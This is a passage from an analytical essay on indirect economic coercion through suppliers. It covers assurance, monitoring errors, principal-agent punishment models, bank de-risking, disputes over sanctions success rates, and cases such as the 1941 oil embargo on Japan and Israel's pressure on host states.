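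South Africa refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s partly because its leaders believed that sanctions over apartheid would continue whatever they did about nuclear weapons. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 after the Obama administration separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy. American and British officials spent months in 2003 persuading Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, that they wouldn't attack once he had disarmed. They also showed him intelligence they already had, so that he wouldn't fear giving himself away by confessing.

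These cases make joint threats look riskier than they did from the supplier's side. A coercer can safely threaten several losses over one demand, as long as it drops all of the threats when the target meets that demand. If it ties several demands to one threat, the target gains nothing by meeting only one of them.

### The oil embargo on Japan

Japan's reaction to the American oil embargo of 1941 is the most damaging example of a failed assurance. Japan got about 80 percent of its oil from the United States and could hardly replace it. In the condition's terms, V was enormous, s was small, and q was beyond doubt once the embargo had begun.

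*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* traces what happened when the United States imposed oil sanctions on Japan. Franklin Roosevelt wanted to tighten the restrictions gradually and keep Tokyo uncertain about them. After the oil sanctions began, Ambassador Kichisaburō Nomura offered significant concessions on 28 August, including language about non-aggression much like what the Americans had requested in April. Roosevelt replied on 3 September with two more conditions. Nomura offered further concessions the next day, but the United States refused again and ended the talks.

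At an imperial conference on 6 September, Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe argued that a permanent embargo would slowly weaken Japan's defences. The government decided to keep negotiating while it prepared for war. When talks resumed in November, Nomura was ready to comply, but the Americans added ten demands on 26 November. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would remain whatever they did, and chose to fight.

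The chapter concedes that no theory of coercion fully explains a war begun by a fanatical and militaristic government. Large demands would have raised B and cast doubt on a, and either change could tip the condition towards refusal. Nomura's offers are the best reason to think that assurance mattered, since they suggest that Tokyo would have made some concessions for its oil, though it is harder to know how large they would have been.

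### Two parties have to keep the promise

Roosevelt controlled the oil himself, but indirect coercion adds a difficulty because the customer needs both the coercer and the supplier to keep their word. Deliveries resume only if the coercer allows them and the supplier wants to make them.

If the customer gives the supplier a 90 percent chance of keeping its word and the coercer a 60 percent chance, and the two are independent, then a is 0.54. The left side of the condition falls to about 20 in the example, and the customer refuses. A supplier with a long, friendly record can't make up for a coercer the customer doesn't trust. North Korea may have trusted China to restore its oil in 2017, but it also had to wonder whether the Treasury would let Chinese banks handle the payments.

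The coercer can make the threat more effective by giving up some control. It could publish its conditions and commit to lifting penalties on the supplier as soon as the customer meets them, or it could let someone the customer trusts decide whether the customer has met them. Either measure helps because it makes it harder for the coercer to raise its demands later, which is probably also why coercers are slow to offer it.

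### Fear of the next demand

Even a customer that trusts the current offer may worry that giving in will hurt it later. Drezner argues that governments care more about this when they expect frequent conflict with the coercer. A concession gives an adversary an asset to use in the next dispute and gives the government a reputation for yielding. An ally of the coercer can concede on one issue with less worry about later disputes.

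This amounts to adding a future cost, F, to the right side of the condition:

(a + q − 1)(1 − s)V ≥ B + F

In the first row of the table, the left side was 42 and B was 30, so a friendly customer that expects no future cost from yielding complies. A customer facing the same shortage that puts this future cost at 15 refuses, because the left side would need to be 45.

Coercers are also more eager to pressure adversaries than allies, because they too consider the lasting advantage a concession would bring. Drezner therefore expects them to use economic pressure most often where it wins the smallest concessions. He tested this on Russia's dealings with the fourteen other former Soviet states, because Russia made similar demands of them all and had economic leverage over each. Russia coerced its adversaries more often and accepted higher costs to do it, but its allies made far larger concessions.

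Working through a supplier may avoid some of this resistance if the customer is on better terms with the supplier than with the coercer, because granting a supplier's quiet request looks less like surrender. But this advantage probably disappears once the coercer publicly takes credit for the pressure, because the customer then knows it is conceding to an adversary.

Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* shows how a concession can lead directly to a larger demand. In his model of military threats, a coercer can't tell whether its target is "tough" or "weak", meaning whether the target would lose little or a lot in a war, but it can learn from how the target responds. A second dispute may follow the first.

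Suppose each dispute is over something worth 1, and each side has an even chance of winning a war over it. War would reduce a tough target's payoff by 0.1 and a weak target's by 0.3. The weak target can expect 0.2 from fighting (0.5 − 0.3), so in a single dispute it would give up as much as 0.8. A tough target would give up no more than 0.6.

Now suppose there is a second dispute that counts half as much as the first. If the weak target gives up 0.8, the coercer learns that it is weak and demands 0.8 again. The target keeps 0.2 each time, which is worth 0.3 in total. If it fights the first time, the coercer mistakes it for a tough target and demands only 0.6 the next time. The target then gets 0.2 followed by 0.4, which is worth 0.4 in total. So it fights over a demand it would have accepted in a single dispute, and the coercer has to lower the first demand to 0.7 to avoid a fight.

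A customer that gives in to a supply threat likewise reveals how badly it needs the supply. Holding out might persuade the coercer that the customer has good substitutes, even if it has none and is suffering. The comparison with war is loose, because a war ends with a winner, while a shortage can continue long enough to show the coercer how well the customer is coping.

In *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, Sechser (2018) found evidence from more than 200 coercive threats that states were more willing to give in when they did not expect future challenges. This is consistent with the finding in his *Goliath's Curse* (2010) that threats against much weaker states often fail. A strong state can easily return with another demand, and it is tempted to ask for more in the first place because it is strong.

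### Threats and imposed sanctions

Judging economic pressure by the sanctions governments have imposed can make it look weaker than it is. A customer that would rather comply than lose supply has good reason to comply before the supply stops, so the customers that are cut off are mostly those that had already decided they could bear the loss.

Eaton and Engers show in *Sanctions* (1992) that a threat alone can change the target's conduct, even when carrying it out would hurt both sides, as long as it depends on what the target does next. How much the target concedes still depends on how much sanctions would hurt each side. Because threats alone can work, Lacy and Niou argue in *A Theory of Economic Sanctions and Issue Linkage* (2004) that studies of sanctions have to include the threats that precede sanctions.

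Suppose the gains that 100 customers get from the harmful conduct run evenly from 1 to 100. They all face the threat in the first row of the table, where the left side is 42, and 42 comply at once. The supplier then cuts off the other 58, which removes any doubt that it would carry out the threat. This raises q to 1 and the left side to 54, so another 12 customers comply to get their supply back. Someone who counted only the cut-offs would record 12 successes out of 58, or about a fifth, although the pressure changed the conduct of 54 of the 100 customers.

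Successes of this kind are easy to miss because they may leave little public trace. In the mid-1970s, the United States pressed South Korea to abandon its attempt to acquire nuclear weapons. Drezner notes that the public learned of the pressure only afterwards, and that South Korea's government would not comment. The dispute with North Korea in the 1990s, by contrast, was public. He thinks scholars came to underrate sanctions because they studied highly public disputes between enemies.

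A coercer still cannot rely on threats it never carries out. Customers would notice, and q would fall for all of them. A supplier may have to cut off one customer, even with little chance of changing that customer's mind, to keep the others complying.

### Near-total control

A coercer's power over an input grows much faster as its control approaches 100 percent. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024) calls the difference between controlling 85 and 95 percent "enormous", because a medium-sized country would fall back on the extra 10 percent if the coercer didn't control it.

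The reason lies in how their model treats substitution. Buyers can replace one source of an input with another, but only imperfectly, so each is worse off with fewer sources to combine. With a standard function of the type they use, and an elasticity of substitution of 3, the cost of an input after a cut-off rises with the square root of 1 divided by the share that remains. (An elasticity of 3 means that if one source becomes 1 percent dearer relative to another, buyers shift their relative purchases by about 3 percent.)

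| Share the coercer controls | Cost of the input after a cut-off, if it was 1 before |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 85% | 2.6 |
| 90% | 3.2 |
| 95% | 4.5 |
| 99% | 10 |

These figures are illustrative, not estimates from the paper, but they follow the same pattern. When the alternative grows from 1 to 10 percent of the market, the loss from a cut-off falls from 10 to 3.2. Growth from 10 to 50 percent lowers it only to 1.4. Clayton and colleagues make this point about American financial power, which a rival payment system would reduce more by gaining a small share of the market than by growing later.

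The pattern is a property of the function, and the estimates build on it. They use data on what each country spends on domestic and foreign inputs, along with a plausible range of assumed elasticities. They are not based on observations of countries that lost 95 percent of an input. Under the function, the customer can also buy more from its remaining sources at the old price. If those sources have no spare capacity, an alternative with 10 percent of the market may not help much in a crisis.

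### Customers that prepare in advance

A customer that expects pressure can make more of the supply replaceable in advance. In the first row of the table, the customer complies, and its expected position is worth 94, which is 100 from the supply less a 10 percent risk of losing 60. If it had already raised the replaceable share from 0.4 to 0.7, it would refuse instead. Its expected position would then be worth 106, which is 100 from the supply plus 30 from the conduct, less an 80 percent risk of losing 30.

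The alternative source is therefore worth 12 to the customer if the demand is certain to come, and 6 if the chance is one in two. The customer will build the source if building it costs less than that, even if the source is too expensive to use in normal times. Building it becomes more attractive when the coercer issues threats more often.

Russia prepared in this way after the United States and its allies sanctioned it in 2014 over Crimea. It developed a system for sending financial messages between banks, in case it lost access to SWIFT, the international network that most banks use. It also cut its other financial ties to the American-led coalition. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the coalition's financial power over Russia had roughly halved by 2021, and they think this partly explains why the financial sanctions after the 2022 invasion had a limited effect.

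In their model, as in their Huawei example, the process reinforces itself. Each country that leaves a shared payment system makes it less attractive to the rest, which they call a "fragmentation doom loop". Each country protects itself without considering how its exit harms the others, and all of them can end up poorer.

A dominant country may therefore gain by accepting rules that limit its own use of coercion. If other countries believe the rules will hold, they have less reason to pay for alternatives and will stay dependent. Breaking an assurance can give the current customer less reason to comply and give every other customer a reason to find another supplier before it is coerced too.

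Customers seem to do less to reduce their dependence on a supplier when it makes offers than when it makes threats. In *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, firms that might lose an input move production home beforehand, while the prospect of aid has more muted effects because missing out on it would leave them no worse off than before. A supplier that makes additional deliveries conditional on good conduct may therefore keep its leverage longer than one that threatens to cut existing deliveries.

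### Denying the resource to a customer that won't give in

Some customers will refuse whatever the supplier threatens, so the only option left is to deny them supply. Denial works only if the customer can no longer get as much as the harmful activity needs. The customer's gain (B) and its trust in the supplier's promise (a) no longer affect the outcome.

The customer in the third row of the table refuses because it doesn't trust the assurance. With a replaceable share of 0.4, it can still get, say, 40 of the 100 units it used to receive. If the harmful activity needs 50 units, the cut-off stops it through denial, even though compellence failed. If the activity needs only 10, the customer can supply it first and leave everyone else short.

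In the first row, by contrast, the activity needs only 10 units. The customer could continue it after a cut-off, but may comply because continuing isn't worth the damage to everything else. Resources that a whole economy uses, such as fuel or access to dollars, are therefore better suited to compellence. Denial works best with inputs that the harmful activity needs in large amounts and the customer can't get elsewhere. ASML's machines for making advanced chips are a good candidate, but only while China cannot make or buy close substitutes.

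Cutting off supply takes effect only as the customer uses up its stocks, and a customer that sees this coming may act before they run out. A cut-off that gradually disarms an opponent can give it a reason to fight sooner. In September 1941, Konoe warned about the oil that Japan would no longer have if it waited.

Pursuing denial can also make compellence fail. Under a permanent embargo, a is zero, so the condition can't hold even if the cut-off is certain. American officials took this risk in 2017 when they pursued both aims against North Korea.

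The two aims are easier to combine if each uses a different resource. The coercer could permanently ban sales of missile parts, whatever the customer does, and have the supplier deliver oil only if the customer stops testing. The customer would then know which supply it could keep by complying.

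## Observing the harm and keeping the bargain

A threat to cut off supply gives a customer a reason to stop a harm only if someone can tell whether the harm has stopped. The customer's condition left this out by taking the chances of a cut-off as given. A supplier may miss harm that the customer hides, or cut off a customer that has kept its promise.

Let d be the chance that the supplier detects harm that is still going on, and f the chance that it wrongly cuts off a customer that has complied. If the supplier always acts on what it believes, a customer that refuses loses supply with chance d and one that complies loses it with chance f. Complying is the better choice if

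(d − f) × L ≥ B

where L is the loss from a cut-off and B is still the gain from the harm. Take a loss of 60 and a gain of 30. If d is 0.8 and f is 0.1, the left side is 42 and the customer complies. If d is 0.6 and f is 0.3, the left side is 18 and it refuses. A coercer that fully intends to keep its word can therefore still give poor assurance, because it keeps mistaking compliance for cheating.

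Stricter policing doesn't necessarily help, since it usually raises both d and f. Suppose the supplier watches for three independent signs of harm. Each appears 70 percent of the time when the harm continues and 20 percent of the time when it has stopped.

| Signs needed for a cut-off | d | f | (d − f) × 60 | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.97 | 0.49 | 29 | refuses |
| Any two | 0.78 | 0.10 | 41 | complies |
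| All three | 0.34 | 0.01 | 20 | refuses |

The strictest rule catches almost every offender and still fails, because about half of the customers that obey lose their supply as well.

### Covert support for rebels

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) divides international cooperation into two problems. States first bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt, and then they have to enforce the deal they chose. Fearon models enforcement as a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. States that agree on a deal can still fail to enforce it.

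Schultz (2010), in *The Enforcement Problem in Coercive Bargaining*, models a bargain in which one side can cheat in secret. One state controls a policy that harms another and can change it covertly at any time. The other state can only threaten or use force to keep the policy within agreed limits. Schultz applies the model mainly to governments that support rebels in a neighbouring country.

The sponsor knows what it sends across the border, but the neighbour sees mainly how hard the rebels fight. They may fight harder because they have found new recruits or bought weapons elsewhere, so the neighbour can't be sure from one month's violence whether the sponsor's support has stopped or resumed.

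In an invented example, support for the rebels is worth 20 a year to the sponsor and costs the neighbour 50. The neighbour offers the sponsor 30 a year to stop. If the sponsor stops, it will be 10 better off and the neighbour 20 better off. But the sponsor could take the 30 and secretly continue the support, for a total of 50.

The neighbour can protect itself by ending the deal for good when it suspects cheating. Suppose the sponsor values each year's income at nine-tenths of the previous year's. If the neighbour never raises a false alarm, the deal holds as long as it would detect a year of cheating at least 22 percent of the time. If it raises a false alarm in one honest year out of ten, it needs to detect cheating at least 52 percent of the time. False alarms narrow the gap between the detection rate d and the false alarm rate f. They also shorten the expected life of the deal, so the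 sponsor has less to lose by cheating.

Damaging conflict can follow even though both sides would prefer the deal. If the neighbour never responded to a rise in rebel attacks, the sponsor would cheat every year. So the neighbour has to act on evidence it knows is unreliable, and it will sometimes retaliate against a sponsor that has kept its word. If its evidence is too poor, no deal will hold.

Schultz shows that monitoring and concessions both reduce the problem. In the example, monitoring raises d directly. Raising the payment from 30 to 40 lowers the detection rate the neighbour needs from 52 to 31 percent, because the sponsor has more to lose. The neighbour still saves 10 a year while the deal lasts.

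His data fit this account. When one state supported rebels in another, the two were substantially more likely to have a militarised dispute, their disputes killed more people, and violence was more likely to recur. Schultz concludes that agreements to limit rebel support are unlikely to reduce violence between states unless they come with monitoring, or with concessions from the state the rebels are fighting. *Fighting at Home, Fighting Abroad*, by Gleditsch, Salehyan and Schultz, also links civil wars to disputes between states and identifies retaliation for rebel support as one of the causes.

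The link may be weaker than it looks. Hostile governments are more likely both to arm each other's rebels and to fight each other. Researchers can also count only the support that somebody discovered, so their data leave out sponsors who stayed secret and therefore provoked nobody.

A sponsor can also be tempted to cheat when the rebels have no chance of winning. Qiu argues in *State Support for Rebels and Interstate Bargaining* that governments support even weak and unfriendly groups because fighting them uses up a rival's resources, which gives the sponsor leverage in other disputes. A sponsor that kept a promise to stop its support would give up this leverage.

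### Hidden effort by a go-between

An indirect coercer has to monitor both the supplier and its customer. If North Korea had continued testing missiles after China agreed to restrict oil shipments to it, Washington might not have known whether China was still sending the oil, smugglers were supplying it, or North Korea was using its stockpiles.

Padró i Miquel and Yared (2012), in *The Political Economy of Indirect Control*, model a simpler relationship with a similar difficulty, in which a government (the "principal") relies on a local authority (the "agent") to prevent disturbances such as riots or raids. One of their examples is Rome, which controlled the client states around its empire with subsidies, favours and the threat of military intervention.

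In each period the principal either leaves the job to the agent or intervenes. If the principal stays out, the agent chooses between high and low effort, and only the agent knows which it chose. Both then see the size of the disturbance. Large disturbances are more likely after low effort, but they can also happen through bad luck after high effort.

If the principal intervenes, it suppresses the disturbances itself and decides how much force to use beyond what that requires. The extra force burdens the principal and hurts the agent, but does little to prevent disturbances. For example, the principal might extend a curfew from riot-prone neighbourhoods to the whole region.

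Both sides do best when the agent makes a high effort and the principal stays out. This wouldn't happen in a single period, because the agent would have no reason to make the effort. The principal would expect this and intervene with minimal force, which it prefers to relying on an idle agent.

The principal and the agent can do better when they deal with each other repeatedly. The agent works hard until a large enough disturbance occurs. The principal then intervenes with extra force for a time and withdraws, and the agent resumes its effort. The agent works hard because it fears another intervention. The principal punishes, even though doing so also hurts the principal, because the agent would stop making an effort if the disturbance went unpunished.

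During the cooperative periods, the agent is working hard, so every disturbance that triggers a punishment is bad luck. The principal could work this out, but it has to punish anyway, since an agent that expected forgiveness would stop trying. Padró i Miquel and Yared prove that repeated, costly interventions are part of the best arrangement the principal and agent can reach under these limits. An outside observer who sees a second or third round of punishment therefore can't infer that the first one failed.

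A weakness of the arrangement is that, after a disturbance, both sides would be better off if they agreed to skip the punishment and start afresh. Padró i Miquel and Yared acknowledge that if the two sides could always renegotiate this way, only permanent control by the principal would survive.

### Harsh punishments and long ones

If the principal could bind itself in advance, it would make every punishment permanent. It could then reserve punishment for very large disturbances, which rarely happen when the agent is working hard. This is compatible with the earlier argument for assurance, because a hardworking agent would still have a good chance of avoiding punishment.

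But the principal can't commit itself to keep punishing. Using extra force forever would leave it worse off than running the place itself, so it would eventually stop. It will use extra force only if it expects cooperation to resume, and the more force it uses, the sooner cooperation has to resume to make the force worthwhile. A credible punishment therefore can't be both very harsh and very long.

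Suppose a return to cooperation next year is worth 40 to the principal in today's money. The principal will spend 4 a year on extra force if the chance of cooperation resuming each year is at least 10 percent, and 16 a year if the chance is at least 40 percent. More force does more damage, but with diminishing returns, so the agent loses 2 plus 4 times the square root of the spending. The agent discounts future losses by a tenth each year.

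| Yearly spending on extra force | Average length of punishment | Agent's loss per year | Agent's total loss in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | permanent | 2 | 20 |
| 1 | 40 years | 6 | 49 |
| 4 | 10 years | 10 | 53 |
| 16 | 2.5 years | 18 | 39 |
| 40 | 1 year | 27 | 27 |

The most violent punishment is a weaker threat than a moderate one because the agent knows that it will soon be over. The principal does best to choose the level that costs the agent most in total, here around 4, because it then has to punish least often. (The example keeps the value of cooperation fixed, while in the full model that value depends on the punishment too.)

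If preventing disturbances becomes harder for the agent, the principal has to intervene more often and with more force, but for shorter periods. If force becomes easier for the principal to use, the principal does best to use more of it without intervening more often.

A supplier that loses revenue during a suspension faces a similar limit. A total cut-off lasting a year would ruin it, but it might credibly stop all deliveries for a month or a fifth of them for a year. However, a customer with three months of fuel in storage would hardly notice a total suspension of one month. Stockpiles are therefore a reason for longer and milder suspensions than the model would imply.

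Padró i Miquel and Yared compare their model with the early Roman Empire, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and the Chechen wars. In all three, governments intervened repeatedly and temporarily, and outside observers often thought the force was excessive. The cases fit the model, but revenge or domestic politics could produce the same pattern.

### Customers that cannot comply

Some governments want to keep a bargain but can't control their own people, as happened in Albania during the sanctions on Yugoslavia. *Weak Sovereignty and Interstate War* models this problem. A foreign state proposes terms, and the domestic government either accepts them or goes to war. If it accepts, it decides how much to spend on enforcement, and a group of its subjects then decides whether to violate the agreement. The harsher the terms, the more the group gains by violating them.

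Suppose the two governments are dividing something worth 100. War would leave the foreign state with 50 and the domestic government with 20, and destroy the rest. If everyone obeyed, the foreign state could take 80 and leave 20, which is just enough for the domestic government to accept.

Now suppose a group of smugglers could gain half of whatever the foreign state takes, minus the 10 it costs to hide what they do. To deter them, the government must prepare a penalty as large as their gain, and each unit of penalty costs it 1. The foreign state can then take only 60, which leaves the government with 40. The smugglers' gain would be 20, so the government spends 20 on deterring them and keeps 20, as much as it could have got from war. The foreign state has in effect paid for the enforcement, but it still gets more than the 50 it would get from war.

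If enforcement costs twice as much, the foreign state can take only 50 and has nothing to gain from peace. If it costs more than that, the foreign state prefers war. The foreign state may also tolerate violations that do little damage and would be expensive to prevent.

Paying for enforcement also requires a government that will enforce the deal once it has the money. It will do so only if a violation would hurt it more than enforcement would. Smuggling deprives a government of customs revenue, which gives it its own reason to police the border. Serbia's government had less reason to restrain the nationalists who crossed into Austrian Bosnia in June 1914, since most of the harm fell on Austria-Hungary.

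Western governments paid for compliance when Germany reunified. Mikhail Gorbachev was likely to accept a phased withdrawal of Soviet troops from East Germany, but it wasn't clear that the troops would go. They were badly fed and feared losing their savings when the East German currency disappeared. The settlement let them exchange their savings for West German marks at two to one. West Germany also committed just over 1 billion marks towards housing the troops in the second half of 1990, and 12 billion for new homes in the Soviet Union.

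The United States chose to use force against Mexico in 1916. President Venustiano Carranza was fighting several rebel groups with an army whose loyalty was doubtful, and he couldn't stop Pancho Villa from raiding Columbus, New Mexico. American troops crossed the border within days and scattered Villa's forces, though they never caught him. Concessions would have required the United States to give up a great deal, and Carranza had little capacity to use them.

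This choice is less attractive for a coercer that can only cut off supply. American troops in Mexico weakened the raiders themselves, whereas a fuel cut-off leaves the offending group in place and may leave the government with less money to police it.

The customer's condition can show when aid would do more than a larger threat. Suppose a government would have to give up 30 to restrain its militants, and their attacks would still succeed half the time. With d at 0.8 and f at 0.1, it would lose supply 45 percent of the time if it tried and 80 percent of the time if it didn't. The difference, multiplied by a loss of 60, is 21, which is less than 30, so the government doesn't try. If the coercer trains and equips border guards so that the attacks succeed only one time in five, the figure rises to 33.6 and the government makes the effort.

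*Weak Sovereignty and Interstate War* assumes that everyone can see how much a government spends on enforcement. If the coercer can't see the spending, a government paid in advance may keep the money and blame the next attack on bad luck. Paying it after results gives it a reason to try, but it then has to find its own money for enforcement.

### Why suppliers drop lawful customers

Even a fairly accurate supplier will make most of its mistakes against lawful customers, because they far outnumber the harmful ones. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 customers are causing harm. With d at 0.8 and f at 0.1, the supplier cuts off 8 of those 10, along with 99 lawful customers.

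The coercer often makes this worse by punishing only missed violations. Suppose a bank has 100 clients who bring in 2 each, and one of them is a front for a sanctioned buyer. If the bank serves the front, it expects to pay 500 in penalties. Checking every client would reliably identify the front, at a cost of 3 per client.

| What the bank does | Result without a charge for dropping lawful clients | Result with a charge of 1.10 each |
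|---|---|---|
| Keeps all 100 | −300 | −300 |
| Checks them and drops the front | −102 | −102 |
| Drops all 100 | 0 | −109 |

If the bank isn't charged for dropping lawful clients, it does best by dropping everyone, including the 99 who are lawful. Bankers call this "de-risking". A small charge for each lawful client dropped makes checking the cheapest option. The coercer could get the same result by paying for the checks, or come closer to it by promising not to punish a bank that carried out agreed checks and still missed something.

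De-risking may suit a coercer that only wants to deny customers supplies, but it gives those customers no reason to curb the harm. If suppliers drop every customer from a certain country or industry, d and f are both 1 for those customers, so (d − f) × L is zero, as it would be under a plain embargo.

### Measures that miss the harm

The harm itself may be hard to see, so a coercer often sets conditions on something it can measure, such as the number of attacks, shipments or arrests. Similarly, a compute provider may find it easier to measure how much processing a customer uses than to learn what the processing is for.

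A customer can sometimes meet such a condition without reducing the harm. A government that has promised to close the rebel camps along a border can move the camps inland, where the coercer's drones don't fly. Suppose it would lose 5 by moving them and 30 by giving up the rebels. It moves them, and the coercer sees the border camps close and restores supply.

To prevent this, the coercer needs some chance, d′, of detecting harm that continues after the customer has met the measure. If meeting the measure costs the customer e, it will stop the harm itself only if

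(d′ − f) × L ≥ B − e

If L is 60, B is 30, e is 5 and f is 0.1, d′ has to be at least 0.52. Even a reliable photograph of an empty camp does not raise d′. The coercer can also raise e by choosing a measure that is harder to meet while the harm continues. If e reaches 30, the customer no longer gains by evading the condition.

Measuring results avoids some of this evasion, but it can penalize the customer for bad luck. A government that has cut off the rebels may still see them launch a large attack with stored weapons, just as the agent in Padró i Miquel and Yared's model can face a large disturbance after exerting high effort. Measuring effort is fairer to an honest customer, but a dishonest one can fake effort more easily than results, for example by arresting people who had nothing to do with the attacks.

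President Wilson used both kinds of measure in Mexico. He decided to withdraw American troops in January 1917 after verifying that the cross-border attacks had stopped and that Carranza's troops had shown they could fight Villa's forces, if not defeat them. The attacks might have stopped only because American troops were there, but the record of Carranza's troops was some evidence that they could keep the raiders back after the Americans left.

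Better measures usually require more access to the customer's territory, records or equipment. An honest customer may refuse because inspectors could discover military or commercial secrets unrelated to the harm. If the coercer treats every refusal as a sign of guilt, f rises again.

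## What happened when states worked through another state

Most arguments about how often economic pressure works concern one collection of cases, which Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott began compiling in 1982. Drezner used it to test how sanctions coalitions perform. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, count 70 successes in 204 attempts, or 34 percent. In an earlier edition, they had counted 40 successes in 115 cases. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed those 40, accepted five, and put the success rate below 5 percent.

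### What counts as a success

Hufbauer and colleagues score each case from 1 to 4 on how far the coercer got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much sanctions contributed. They multiply the two scores and count 9 or more as a success. Since 4 × 2 is only 8, a success needs at least 3 on both, meaning that the coercer got at least part of what it wanted and sanctions contributed substantially. Both scores are judgements based heavily on what earlier scholars concluded about each case.

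Pape uses a stricter test for whether sanctions succeeded. The target must have conceded a significant part of the demand after the coercer threatened or imposed sanctions, and there must be no better explanation for the concession. He often found that military force explained it better.

| Pape's verdict on the 40 claimed successes | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Force, or the threat of it, decided the outcome | 18 | Nigerian troops overran Biafra |
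| The target made no meaningful concession | 8 | Taiwan promised to stop reprocessing nuclear fuel but continued |
| It was a trade dispute | 6 | Peru compensated an American oil company for seized assets |
| The evidence doesn't settle it | 3 | The Netherlands gave up Indonesia under both military and economic pressure |
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 | Canada dropped a plan to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem |

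The largest group concerns how to treat cases like Rhodesia, where sanctions began in 1965 and white minority rule ended in 1979. Hufbauer and colleagues score the result 4 and the contribution of sanctions 3, then multiply the two to get 12, which they count as a clear success. Pape credits the guerrillas. He says sanctions did little damage to the Rhodesian economy for ten years, and that the government sought terms only after the guerrillas gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese aid.

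Elliott replied that the study was about whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it, and Pape defended his count in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. A government deciding whether to add sanctions to a military campaign wants to know whether they would contribute. But a coercer whose only leverage is over a supplier needs to know what economic pressure does by itself, and Pape's count is the better guide to that.

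Pape's estimate is probably a little too pessimistic, though. If a target conceded long after sanctions began but soon after a military threat, he credits the threat unless the target's leaders said otherwise. That rule can miss cases where sanctions had already worn the target down. He also gets "less than 5 percent" by dividing five successes by all 115 cases, although he argues that 30 of them don't belong in the collection. Without those 30, by his own reckoning, the rate is 6 percent, or 9 percent if the three unsettled cases count as successes.

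The two sides agree more about which demands succeed. Hufbauer and colleagues find that sanctions with modest aims, such as freeing a prisoner, worked 51 percent of the time. Attempts to change a regime or a major policy worked about 30 percent of the time, and attempts to stop minor military adventures 21 percent. Pape considers the issues in three of his five successes trivial.

Pape and Hufbauer and colleagues disagree about whether greater economic damage produces more concessions. Pape looked at the eight cases in which sanctions cost the target at least 4.6 percent of its national product, and found one success and one case he couldn't settle. Iraq lost 48 percent of its national product for over five years without giving in. He thinks nationalism makes people willing to suffer for what they see as the national interest, and that rulers can shift the losses onto groups with no power.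 In Rhodesia, black incomes fell while white living standards rose. Hufbauer and colleagues find that the cost to the target is among the more reliable predictors of success. With only five successes overall, Pape's test could hardly have detected a pattern unless it was very strong.

Indirect coercion needs two successes in a row, and neither count was designed to measure it. Suppose the coercer asks a modest favour of the supplier, and the supplier then demands a major change from the customer. If Hufbauer and colleagues' success rates applied, 51 percent for the first step and 30 percent for the second, and the steps were independent, about 15 percent of attempts would work. This is only a rough guide, since both rates come from cases where a government pressured its target directly. But it suggests why a strategy can look promising at each step and still usually fail.

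### Host states that could deliver

Israel has the longest record of pressing one party to restrain another. Pearlman and Atzili began their study of it by asking why, in the 2006 war, Israel would bombard Lebanon to make it stop Hezbollah, when the state was known to be weak and the armed group strong.

They followed Israeli decisions from the aftermath of the 1948 war to the present and examined the origins, internal make-up and institutions of the Arab regimes that Israel accused of harbouring its enemies. Because Israel pressed host states only some of the time, and in different ways, they could compare periods and places.

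Host regimes cared more about their own survival than about the armed struggle they publicly supported. A strong regime would therefore restrain an armed group when it had to do so to survive, but pressure on a weak regime was "bound to fail".

Israel kept pressing weak hosts anyway. Pearlman and Atzili attribute this to strategic culture, the beliefs and habits that lead officials to see retaliation as necessary even when the policy is "prone to backfire", as Northwestern University's summary puts it. If they are right, this slightly strengthens their main finding, because a state acting from habit leaves many more cases of weak hosts to study than one that picks only promising targets.

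The finding comes from one coercer and one long conflict, and it depends on judging a regime's strength separately from how well it performed. A review in South Asian Voices that applies the argument to India shows how difficult that can be, because the reviewer measures strength by institutional competence, legitimacy at home and control of territory.

In the 1990s, two insurgent groups from north-east India moved into Bhutan and launched attacks from there. Bhutan ignored them at first, and it was doubtful whether its army could expel them. From 1999, India made clear that their presence was unacceptable, and the groups also began to threaten Bhutan's own stability. In December 2003, Bhutan drove them out in its first military operation in 140 years.

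India's dealings with Bhutan are better evidence for helping a willing host than for coercing one, though the review counts them as successful pressure on a strong, cooperative host. India trained Bhutan's army, helped with supplies and medical care, and held back from acting alone. It imposed no sanctions on Bhutan and used no force against it. Bhutan also had its own reasons to act, and much of its strength was recent and came partly from India.

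The review's other success is Pakistan in the 1980s under the military ruler Zia-ul-Haq, whose intelligence service supported Sikh separatists in India. India answered with covert attacks inside Pakistan, and the heads of the two intelligence services eventually agreed that both would stop. Zia's regime could end the support because it was the one providing it. In return, India ended its attacks, so the outcome looks as much like a trade as a surrender.

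Pearlman and Atzili attribute the failures in their Indian cases, from 2001 and 2008, to the weakness of the Pakistani regime. Its intelligence agencies kept helping militants whom the state had banned. The government may have been unable to control its agencies, or the state may never have wanted the help to stop. If a regime counts as strong only when all its parts are willing to act, it's almost true by definition that only strong regimes do what is demanded of them. Pearlman and Atzili warn that India needs a fuller investigation.

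Sobelman's example of failure, Lebanon in the 1990s, is less ambiguous. Israel bombarded the country in 1993 and 1996, driving hundreds of thousands of civilians north in the hope that the Lebanese government would rein in Hezbollah. The government was vulnerable to Israel but had little leverage over Hezbollah. Iran armed the group, and Syria, whose troops dominated Lebanon, protected it, so Israel's pressure on the government did not restrain Hezbollah. The fighting in 1996 ended with an understanding that both sides would spare civilians, which left Hezbollah free to attack Israeli soldiers in southern Lebanon.

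### Two attempts to reach Israel through Washington

In October 1973 the Soviet Union had a more capable go-between, the United States. Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel, and by the last week of the month Israeli troops had crossed the Suez Canal and surrounded Egypt's Third Army. The Soviet Union, which armed Egypt, had almost no leverage over Israel, but Israel was relying on an American airlift of weapons.

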